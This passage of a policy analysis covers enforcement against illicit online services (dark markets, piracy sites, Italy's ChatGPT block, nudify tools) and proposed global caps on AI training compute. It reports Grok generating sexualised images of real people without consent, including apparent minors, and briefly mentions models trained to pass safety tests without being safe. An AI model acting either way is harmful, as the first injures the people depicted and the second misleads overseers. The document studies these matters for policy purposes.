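Police changed their approach in Operation Bayonet. In early July 2017 the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it. Many of its users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and switched off the encryption of private messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses. On 20 July they closed Hansa too and announced the operation.

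van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, traced the 220 sellers who joined a third market, Dream, that July and August. About half had come from AlphaBay alone (the text says 40 per cent, but the chart and the counts imply 50), 8 per cent had used both closed markets, and only 2 per cent had come from Hansa alone. The other 40 per cent had no traceable past. Some were real beginners, but others had probably thrown away months or years of good feedback to start again under a new name. Of the 131 sellers with a known past, a third had changed their username, their encryption key or both.

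Sellers from Hansa therefore seem to have scattered or hidden, while those from AlphaBay moved. But Hansa was far smaller, so it would have supplied few newcomers to Dream in any case. *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web* (Chua, 2021) provides better evidence. It measures trust on Dream by how much a seller gained from a good reputation, which should be worth more when buyers are nervous. The closure of AlphaBay had no significant effect on trust, but the news that police had been running Hansa reduced it significantly.

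Even a small suspicion can be enough to stop a purchase. Suppose that buying from a site is worth 20 dollars more to a customer than it costs, and that being identified by the police would cost the customer the equivalent of 500. The purchase stops being worthwhile once the customer thinks there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that the police run the site, since

20 / (20 + 500) = 3.8 per cent

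One convincing example is enough to create that belief, even if the police run less than 4 per cent of all markets, and it frightens customers of sites that the police have never touched. But when the police close a market without secretly running it first, its customers learn nothing about the next one.

Sellers also cannot replace lost trust by buying a new web address, but they have found ways to carry their reputations with them. When the police closed a market called Archetyp in June 2025, its sellers reappeared on forums within hours, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. They posted messages signed with their old encryption keys to prove to buyers that they were the same people, and moved to other markets. After Hansa, reusing a key was dangerous because it could link a seller's new account to records held by the police. Eight years later sellers did it openly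 and in large numbers, so the fear seems to have faded.

### Film and music copying

Unlike customers of the other two services, most customers of copying sites could get what they want lawfully. Police operations against the groups that make the copies seem to achieve little. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni cite a 2014 study by Décary-Hétu, which found no significant change in the number of active groups or the number of files they released after several international raids on groups that pirated films, games and software.

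Closing a site that distributes the copies has more effect, at least for a while. In June 2011 German police shut kino.to, the country's most popular site for copied films. The economists Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert used browsing records to show that its users watched about 30 per cent less copied video over the next four weeks, but their use of licensed sites rose by only 2.5 per cent. New copying sites soon appeared and the market recovered.

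Seven months later the American authorities closed Megaupload, a much larger site where users stored and shared files. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared 12 countries and found that studios' income from digital films rose most where Megaupload had been most popular. They estimated that the closure raised this income by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the following months. The film industry's trade body helped fund their research centre, which calls for some caution, though comparing countries is sound in principle. Peukert, Claussen and Tobias Kretschmer studied cinema takings and found that only the most widely shown films gained. Smaller films seem to have lost slightly, perhaps because people who watched free copies had been recommending the films to friends.

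British courts instead ordered internet providers to block named sites. Danaher, Smith and Rahul Telang studied three rounds of these blocks by comparing people who had used the sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

| Blocked in the UK | Effect on copying | Effect on lawful viewing |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Users moved to other copying sites or got around the block | No clear change |
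| 19 sites, late 2013 | Fell | Paid streaming up about 12% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Down about 22% among users of the sites | Paid streaming up about 6%, free lawful video up about 10% |

The usual explanation, which is probably right, is that blocking one site fails because users can easily find another, whereas blocking many makes the search more trouble than a subscription. But the lawful alternatives changed too. Netflix opened in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and it offered far more by 2014. It did not reach Germany until 2014, three years after kino.to closed. So in both cases where users merely switched to other copying sites, the lawful alternative was new or missing.

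Other research supports the idea that lawful supply matters in its own right. In December 2007 the American broadcaster NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's online store. Danaher, Smith, Telang and Samita Dhanasobhon found that copying of NBC's programmes then rose by 11.4 per cent relative to copying of other networks' programmes. The extra downloads were about twice the number of copies Apple had been selling, so people who lost the lawful version did more than replace what they used to buy. When NBC returned nine months later, copying fell by a smaller amount that the researchers could not distinguish from zero, which suggests that people who start copying tend to continue.

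Cheap legal music has had a similar effect, although it did not clearly increase the music industry's revenue. Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that Spotify reduced both piracy and paid downloads. About 137 extra streams replaced the sale of one track. At 0.7 cents each, those streams bring in 96 cents, slightly more than the 82 cents from the lost sale.

A 2009 French law allowed the authorities to send warning letters to people who copied music and films, and eventually to cut off their internet connections. Danaher, Smith, Telang and Siwen Chen found that sales of songs on Apple's store in France rose by 22.5 per cent relative to sales in other European countries. The rise began when the law was in the news, before the authorities had sent any letters. But a survey of about 2,000 French internet users by other economists found no sign that the law deterred copying, so it is uncertain how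 much of the rise the law caused.

### What made an effect last

Acting against many sites at once clearly helped in the British blocks, and probably in the 2018 seizures. But the 2022 seizures covered more booters than those of 2018 and had no greater effect. The number of sites that close seems to matter less than which alternatives customers can still find. Operation Onymous closed three large drug markets, but buyers could still go to two other well-stocked ones. The two largest booters survived both waves of seizures.

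The British court-ordered blocks also stayed in force, and copyright owners can ask providers to add a site's new addresses as they appear. A police seizure takes one address on one day, and the operator can buy another the same afternoon. The effect of the NCA's adverts lasted about as long as the NCA paid for them, plus a few months. Each round of police seizures needs months of investigation, but its effect lasts for weeks. Repeating the December 2018 operation every year, with the same result each time, would prevent about 6 per cent of each year's attacks.

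Loss of trust deters customers who have to hand over something valuable before getting anything back. Drug buyers give a stranger their money and home address, and booter customers pay in advance for an attack. People who stream pirated films risk very little, so fake piracy sites would probably deter few of them.

A short disruption can cause a lasting change when users have a lawful substitute, because a viewer who subscribes to a lawful service while piracy sites are down has already paid for next month's films when the sites return. Teenagers who want to knock a rival offline have no lawful way to do it, and most drug buyers have no lawful supply. Among AI services, a blocked chatbot has many lawful alternatives, but a tool for making sexual fakes of real people has none.

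Closing a service can also make the next closure easier or harder. After the 2018 seizures, a single booter held about 60 per cent of the market, which gave the police one obvious target. After kino.to closed, its audience spread over many smaller sites, and closing any one of them would have affected far fewer people.

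## Restrictions on AI services the public wants: Italy's ChatGPT block and sexual deepfake tools

Unlike booter and drug-market operators, who ignored the law until police seized their sites, OpenAI obeyed almost at once when Italy restricted ChatGPT in spring 2023. The Italian case is therefore a good test of what users do when the supplier cooperates and demand stays strong. Software that makes sexual images of real people is a narrower target than ChatGPT, and its suppliers range from some of the world's largest companies to anonymous websites.

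### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) gives several reasons for the order. ChatGPT produced inaccurate personal information and did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the model.

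The order limited OpenAI's use of Italians' data and did not require internet providers to block anything. OpenAI itself cut off users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April.

Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on that data. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or delete false information about themselves and object to the use of their data. It also had to ask users their age, but could wait until September to introduce a system for verifying the answers. The main changes were due by 30 April, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again*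 (2023) reported on 28 April that the service was back.

### Programmers' output

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, the code-sharing site, with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Its preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. On the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 per cent less likely to publish a release, relative to the comparison group. There was no significant difference over the next three working days.

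The 50 per cent figure has become the best-known result about the block, but it depends on very few people. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, and about 23 of them would have published a release on an ordinary day. The estimated fall is 12 people, with a margin of error from 9 to 91 per cent. The main table covers four measures of activity for two groups of users over two periods, and only this one of its 16 results is a statistically significant fall at the 5 per cent level, so it may be a false positive.

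A year later, the two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. Italians became about a third less likely to close an *issue* (a reported bug or task), but this result is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level after a correction for the number of tests.

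Less experienced Italian users, meaning those who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, seem to have done better without ChatGPT. This group would include many professionals. They were about 8 per cent more likely to record some output on a given day, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Only the increase in accepted changes survives the correction. The effect peaked on the second day and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave wrong answers that novices were slow to spot, though they acknowledge that it may simply have distracted novices.

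*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Italian users' productivity fell 8.7 per cent immediately after the block. It notes that some Italians still reached ChatGPT, so the average understates the effect on those who lost it. Programmers who had never used ChatGPT also dilute the average, which makes the estimate harder to believe. If one programmer in five relied on ChatGPT, their productivity would have had to fall by about 44 per cent to produce that average. A loss that large seems unlikely, because GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, worked throughout the block. The effect on programmers was probably small and brief, and the studies differ on whether it was a loss at all.

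### Getting around the block

The simplest way around the block was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian web activity with that of a weighted combination of other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's scale, where 100 is the highest level in the period, and the average rise over the week was 21 points. Use of Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, also rose, but only through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block. The number of people using these rose by about 9 per cent.

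Searches returned towards normal within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this is because people had found a way in, but some may have given up. Neither dataset shows how many people reached ChatGPT. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so the block may have worked better in offices than at home.

Research on financial analysts supports this. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text to check analysts' reports, and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firm. This is a good comparison because both groups were reacting to the same company news. AI-text detectors often make mistakes, but these should affect both groups about equally. An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative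 AI*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened, most of all for firms that few analysts followed.

According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI also did about 8.7 per cent worse during the block. Lost work cannot explain a gap that large, because a firm worth 20 years of its profits would lose only about 0.4 per cent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors may have feared a long ban or stricter European rules, or something else may have hurt those firms that month.

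### National blocks since 2023

The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros in November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's appeal in March 2026 and annulled the decision. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court ruled on a single jurisdictional point and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It argues that the temporary block achieved more than the fine, because it made OpenAI publish a privacy notice and let people keep their data out of training.

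On 30 January 2025 the Garante tried to block another chatbot, China's DeepSeek. The companies behind it said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already downloaded it could still use it, and the website stayed open. Internet providers took no action. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italian law requires them to block sites for illegal betting or copyright infringement but not for breaches of privacy.

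Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), recorded in December 2025 that DeepSeek's web chat was accessible from Italy, so Cross-Border Data Forum's description of DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market is too strong. In the same decision, AGCM welcomed DeepSeek's promise to translate its terms of use into Italian, the first national version of the site anywhere. AGCM was negotiating better conditions for Italian users while another Italian regulator was trying to shut the service out. There seem to be no published figures on how many Italians used DeepSeek before and after the order.

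### Grok's image tools

Unlike demand for lawful help with programming, demand for sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them is harmful in itself. This demand became very visible in late December 2025, when users of Elon Musk's social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of women to put them in bikinis or less.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. X had sued the group in 2023, so the group was not a neutral observer. But The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It also found that Grok had posted about 4.4 million images in total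 over those nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

On 9 January X limited Grok image requests on the network to paying subscribers, and the Times reported that the number of images fell significantly. Days later X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok's public account then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis, though it still showed them in leotards and swimsuits. The limits did not at first cover Grok's separate app and website, where nobody outside the company can count the images.

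Reuters reporters tested what Grok would still produce by submitting photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January, a drop small enough to be chance. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request. So the limits greatly reduced public posting, but probably did much less to stop people who used Grok privately. It is unknown whether others moved to specialised "nudify" sites.

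Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether in January and restored it within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. No one has measured how the blocks affected use in either country.

### App stores and model-sharing sites

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. It put their total downloads at 705 million, using estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic. That total includes general photo and video apps that people mostly download for other reasons, so it exaggerates the problem. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group's inquiry, and Google suspended some. Nobody has measured how many users of these apps found a replacement, and removing an app from a store doesn't delete it from phones that already have it.

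There is better evidence on where suppliers of image models went. People can adapt an open-weight image model to reproduce one person's face, using about 20 photographs and a good home computer. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 such adaptations in 2025, mostly on the site Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent depicted women. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models.

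If the two counts are comparable, about one model in seven had reappeared in one other place within two months. Others were probably circulating in private groups, and the ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The ban also removed models of people who had agreed to them. But someone looking for a model of a particular person now had to know where to look. There seem to be no download figures from after the ban to show how many people gave up.

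### The Take It Down Act and the European ban

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, social platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't ban selling nudify tools, or making an image and keeping it. No one has measured its effect on the use of these tools. The number of removal requests would be a poor measure, because requests will rise as victims learn about the law, even if the number of images falls.

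The EU ban applies further up the supply chain. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban is too new for its effect to have been measured, but Italy's experience suggests that companies with business in Europe will obey it and that anonymous foreign sites may not. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the operator of Clothoff, a nudify service registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop handling Italians' data. It has also formally warned people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make deepfakes (Garante Privacy, 2026).

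Researchers could measure the EU ban's effect fairly easily. Indicator, a publication about online deception, estimated in 2025 that 85 nudify sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. If visits from EU countries fall after December 2026 while visits from elsewhere do not, the ban is probably working. Europeans using VPNs would distort the comparison because they would count as visitors from elsewhere, just as diverted chips distort measurements of chip export controls.

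### Casual and determined users

Defenders of these limits accept that determined people will get around them, but argue that a little inconvenience is enough to stop most people. The Grok episode is the best evidence for this. Image production rose about fourteenfold in days, although nudify sites had been available for years. Most of the new users had apparently not wanted such images enough to look for a special site, pay for it and upload a photograph. Making the tool free and public created much of the demand, so removing the tool should reduce demand too.

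Two other findings support this. The child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 2 per cent said they had made a sexual deepfake of someone. Most of these had got the tool from their phone's app store. That is only about 24 people, but removing the tools from app stores would have made them harder to get for most of the group. Kreitmeir and Raschky also cite a field experiment in which researchers gave Chinese internet users a free tool for getting past the country's filters. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information, so price and difficulty were not the only reasons they had not sought it out.

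How much a restriction reduces harm depends on how much of that harm casual users cause. Suppose that 900 casual users each make two sexual fakes of one person, and 100 determined users each make 50 images of ten people. A restriction stops 80 per cent of the casual users and 10 per cent of the determined ones.

| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making fakes | 1,000 | 270 | 73% |
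| Victims | 1,900 | 1,080 | 43% |
| Images | 6,800 | 4,860 | 29% |

The restriction looks more than twice as effective when measured by users as when measured by images. The number of victims is probably the best measure, because a single fake passed around a school can do as much damage as a dozen. Nobody knows the real proportions, but even on these pessimistic assumptions the restriction spares a great many people. The argument is much weaker for hacking, where a few skilled groups can do most of the damage and are the least likely to give up.

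Deterring casual users of ChatGPT in Italy was mostly harmful, since almost all of them wanted it for lawful purposes. Regular users had the strongest reasons to get around the block. If setting up a VPN takes an hour, a programmer who saves 15 minutes a day with ChatGPT recovers that hour in four working days. During a four-week block, only people who save at least three minutes a day would bother. If the block were permanent, even someone who saves three minutes a week would benefit from setting up a VPN, so more people will probably get around a lasting block on a useful general tool as time passes.

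A teenager who wants one fake picture of a classmate has to spend the same hour getting around a rule whether it lasts a month or ten years. A lasting rule against a narrow, occasional use should therefore hold up better than one against a broad, everyday use, provided that no popular service makes the pictures easy to produce again, as X did in December 2025. The companies that could do this are few and well known, so they are easier to police than the specialised sites, and blocking this one use barely affects their other customers.

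The Italian block also gave the Garante bargaining power, because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and changed its service to get them. A site that exists only to make fake nude images of people has no lawful version to offer, so a regulator gains nothing by lifting the ban and has to keep enforcing it.

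## Proposed worldwide limits on AI computing power

Much of the evasion of AI restrictions has gone through places the rules did not cover. Chinese firms rented chips in Malaysia, and Italians reached ChatGPT through connections in other countries. A worldwide cap on computing power would, in principle, cover those places too. No such cap exists, but researchers published two detailed plans for one in 2025. The evidence on whether a cap would work is indirect and comes from chip smuggling, the pace at which training methods improve, and the state of the hardware inspectors would need.

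Both plans measure training in *FLOP*, short for floating-point operations, which is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into a model.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The stricter plan comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects AI far more capable than people to wipe out humanity if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

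| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve it |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared sites that inspectors monitor |

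The upper limit is below the amount of computing power developers already use to train models. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size running non-stop would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

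A new Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips. Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared sites and list them, with serial numbers where available. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The United States and China would also use their intelligence services to check on every country, including each other.

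A member that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. If there was credible evidence that a country was still working towards superintelligence, other members could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The same measures would apply to countries that had never signed.

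The draft is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries most able to break it. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. Since the council must approve every surprise inspection, either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on the two countries' spies to make up for this.

### The compute pause button

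In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button." They would also ban training above a threshold. They do not settle on a number, but they mention that other proposals use 10²⁵ FLOP, and they want an expert panel to revise whatever limit governments choose. They would add quotas on the number of advanced chips that factories may make, partly modeled on the DEA's yearly production quotas for makers of controlled drugs.

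Chipmakers would report their output and sales to an international registry, run by a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identity so that the registry could record every change of owner. Cloud companies would have to verify the identities of large customers, as banks do.

The plan relies less on force than MIRI's and more on controls built into the chips. Under *offline licensing*, a chip would perform a set number of operations, then stop or slow down until a regulator issued a new licence. The regulator could halt a violator's training by refusing to renew the licence. Companies could also face fines and lose their production licences or their access to chipmaking tools, and countries could face sanctions.

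### Why computing power may be easier to control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the general case for regulating AI through its hardware. They point to four properties of computing power:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold.
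- It is quantifiable, because people can measure and report how much of it someone has or uses.
- Its supply is concentrated, because a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.

The American chip controls have tested some of these properties, and concentration has held up best. Export restrictions on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, have kept those machines out of China, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has helped keep Huawei's output to a few per cent of Nvidia's. Excludability has held up less well. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

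Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Unpowered chips are even harder to find because they use no electricity. Nvidia could not locate about 50,000 of the processors that Megaspeed had imported.

Sastry and colleagues list obstacles to control that remain despite the four properties, including better algorithms and hardware, small specialised models that are dangerous without much computing, and buyers' incentive to evade controls or build their own supply chain.

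### Is a complete stop easier to enforce?

Some supporters of a halt go further and argue that stopping AI would be easier to enforce than regulating it. If some AI work is legal, governments have to agree on which computations to allow. They would probably need safety tests, and each government would prefer tests that suit its own developers. Developers could also train models to pass the tests without being safe. A government that left the treaty with its data centres intact could start a forbidden training run at once, whereas under a halt it would first need years to rebuild the chip industry.

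The history of partial rules supports the first part of this argument. Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the American limits of 2022, and methamphetamine makers switched to whichever form of cold medicine the latest law had exempted. The second part is an argument for something harsher than either plan, because both would let people keep using chips and making new ones. Scher and colleagues accept that dismantling the industry could give the world a decade or more to respond to cheating, but they prefer to keep the industry because existing AI is useful and they think inspections can work. A simple ban also does nothing to reduce demand. During Prohibition, which covered nearly all alcohol, Americans probably still drank well over half as much as before.

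The smuggling figures give a rough idea of how small a leak would be enough to matter. The table uses the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s and assumes that someone could link all the hidden chips into one cluster. The last column is for a training run 1,000 times larger than the draft treaty allows.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
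|---|---|---|
| 16, the most that may stay unmonitored | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,776, the number in one American smuggling plea deal | 7 days | 18 years |
| 10,000, about the smallest site that spies could probably find | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 66,000, a tenth of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 4 hours | 6 months |

One modest smuggling case would therefore be enough to break the treaty's limit within a week. Epoch AI estimates that 3 per cent of the world's computing power has been smuggled into China. A leak of that size hardly changes the balance between two countries' AI industries, but it would be a serious failure for a treaty that aims to prevent even one forbidden system.

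Much larger runs would be harder to carry out undetected, since the table shows that they would need either years or a site that intelligence services would probably notice. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough that somebody could exceed it several times over without getting close to the leading models. Smuggling would probably also be harder under the treaty, because Chinese law doesn't currently forbid the grey market in chips, and a Chinese government that had signed would have to suppress it. The smuggling figures are a poor guide to what would happen if a government signed and then hid chips itself.

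### The rewards for cheating

The more money AI can make, the more a government or company gains by evading a cap while others obey it. For this reason, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study how AI could affect economic growth, doubt that regulation would hold AI back for long. They compare such regulation with Britain's limits on exporting industrial machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned exports of textile machines and forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left for the United States and built spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last limits on machinery exports in 1843.

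The British example is a better guide to algorithms than to chips. A good mechanic could rebuild a spinning frame from memory, but nobody could do that with an ASML lithography machine, which needs parts from hundreds of specialised suppliers. The British laws also had no support from the countries that wanted the machines, whereas a treaty would at least start out signed by the countries that want the chips.

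The incentive to break the limits is still very large. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 10,000 chips would cost around $310 million. At four times that price, which some Chinese resellers have recently quoted, they would cost about $1.25 billion. Most large governments could afford this if they believed the result would be decisive. Fines would not deter them, which is why the enforcement measures in MIRI's draft end with military force.

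Part of the demand for computing power comes from fear of rivals, and a cap could reduce that part. An AI developer that trusts its competitors to stay under a limit has less reason to exceed it, whereas a drug user does not want heroin less because other people have stopped. The best argument for inspections is that they reassure everyone else as well as catching cheats, though a single serious breach that became public could quickly destroy that reassurance.

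### How fast better methods erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, an ability that now needs *K* times the cap will fit under it after

ln K / ln r years

If an ability now takes 1,000 times the computing power the cap allows, the time until it can be achieved under the cap depends heavily on how fast that requirement falls. For the MIRI limit, such an ability now takes a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 100 times the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

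| Fall in computing needed each year | Basis for the rate | Years until the ability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Central estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) | 6.3 |
| 6 times | Slightly above the fast end of their range | 3.9 |
| 16 times | Low end of a later estimate by Aaron Scher | 2.5 |
| 60 times | High end of Scher's estimate | 1.7 |

Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, made a rougher estimate in late 2025 of how quickly developers match the test scores of earlier models.

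The two fastest rates probably overstate how quickly a cap would erode for abilities that no model has yet, because developers who are catching up can learn from a stronger model's answers only after someone has trained that model. But the rates may be about right for abilities that today's leading models already have, which would be the first to become achievable within a cap.

Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. At a threefold improvement per year, another such invention would use up 1.8 years of the cap's effective life at once.

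The rule on small clusters weakens in the same way. If the same chips can do 3 times as much each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep unmonitored chips from becoming more dangerous. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

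The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient chips, which should slow the erosion. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the same ability would take 17 years to fit under the cap. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could keep track of the most important people, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They suggest interviews, whistleblower protections, and auditors inside high-risk organisations.

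A research ban probably would not work that well. A few people with ordinary computers can look for a better algorithm and email their findings abroad, as Phil Zimmermann's supporters did with encryption software. Many trained models would also stay in use, and some could help with the research. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough for this to matter much. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its own measure, its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development the month before, under human supervision. If existing models can do such research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask them to do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder than spotting a new training run.

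Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than before. This could work for a while, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under the rules, and would come after someone had trained the more efficient model.

### Checking what chips are doing

Enforcing a cap on training requires proof of what chips are computing, but a location check, like the timing test for exported chips, can show only where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods that policy writers have proposed for monitoring chips or enforcing limits on them, and found that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed.

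Cloud companies already record customers' chip time for billing, which is the simplest evidence of computing use. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. However, those tests did not include users trying to hide their activity, and a treaty would have to deal mainly with such users.

A meter inside the chip would give better evidence. One design would put up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would block work on the chip unless the owner held a valid licence. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up about half a per cent of an H100. Another design would seal the chip in a case with a second processor that monitored everything it did. No working prototype of either seems to exist. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need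 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely.

That adds up to five and a half to eight years. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 over that period. An ability that needed 1,000 times the cap at the start might therefore fit under it before most chips had a meter. Ansari also warns that the industry may not stay concentrated in a few companies for that long.

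Regulators could introduce offline licensing sooner by updating the software built into existing chips, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded owner could probably get around it. A meter on each chip also cannot detect when someone has split a large training run into many small ones. Limits on the connections between chips were supposed to prevent this, but researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2025 that developers could train a model across separate groups of chips connected at about a hundredth of the usual speed and get similar results.

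Scher and colleagues' treaty would start without any of this. Inspectors would begin with cameras and visits, and data centres they could not check would have to switch off their chips. This is cruder but more realistic, because the IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The seals reveal tampering but don't prevent it, and Ansari thinks governments should require the same of AI hardware. That would be enough when other governments are ready to respond to a broken seal, but it would do much less against a country that had decided to leave the treaty.

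### Would a pause store up progress?

Another objection is that a pause might only delay progress. Chips would keep improving while training was paused, so developers could jump ahead when the pause ended. Writers on AI call this stored-up potential an *overhang*. Sudden progress could be more dangerous than steady progress because society and safety researchers would have less time to adjust to each new level of ability.

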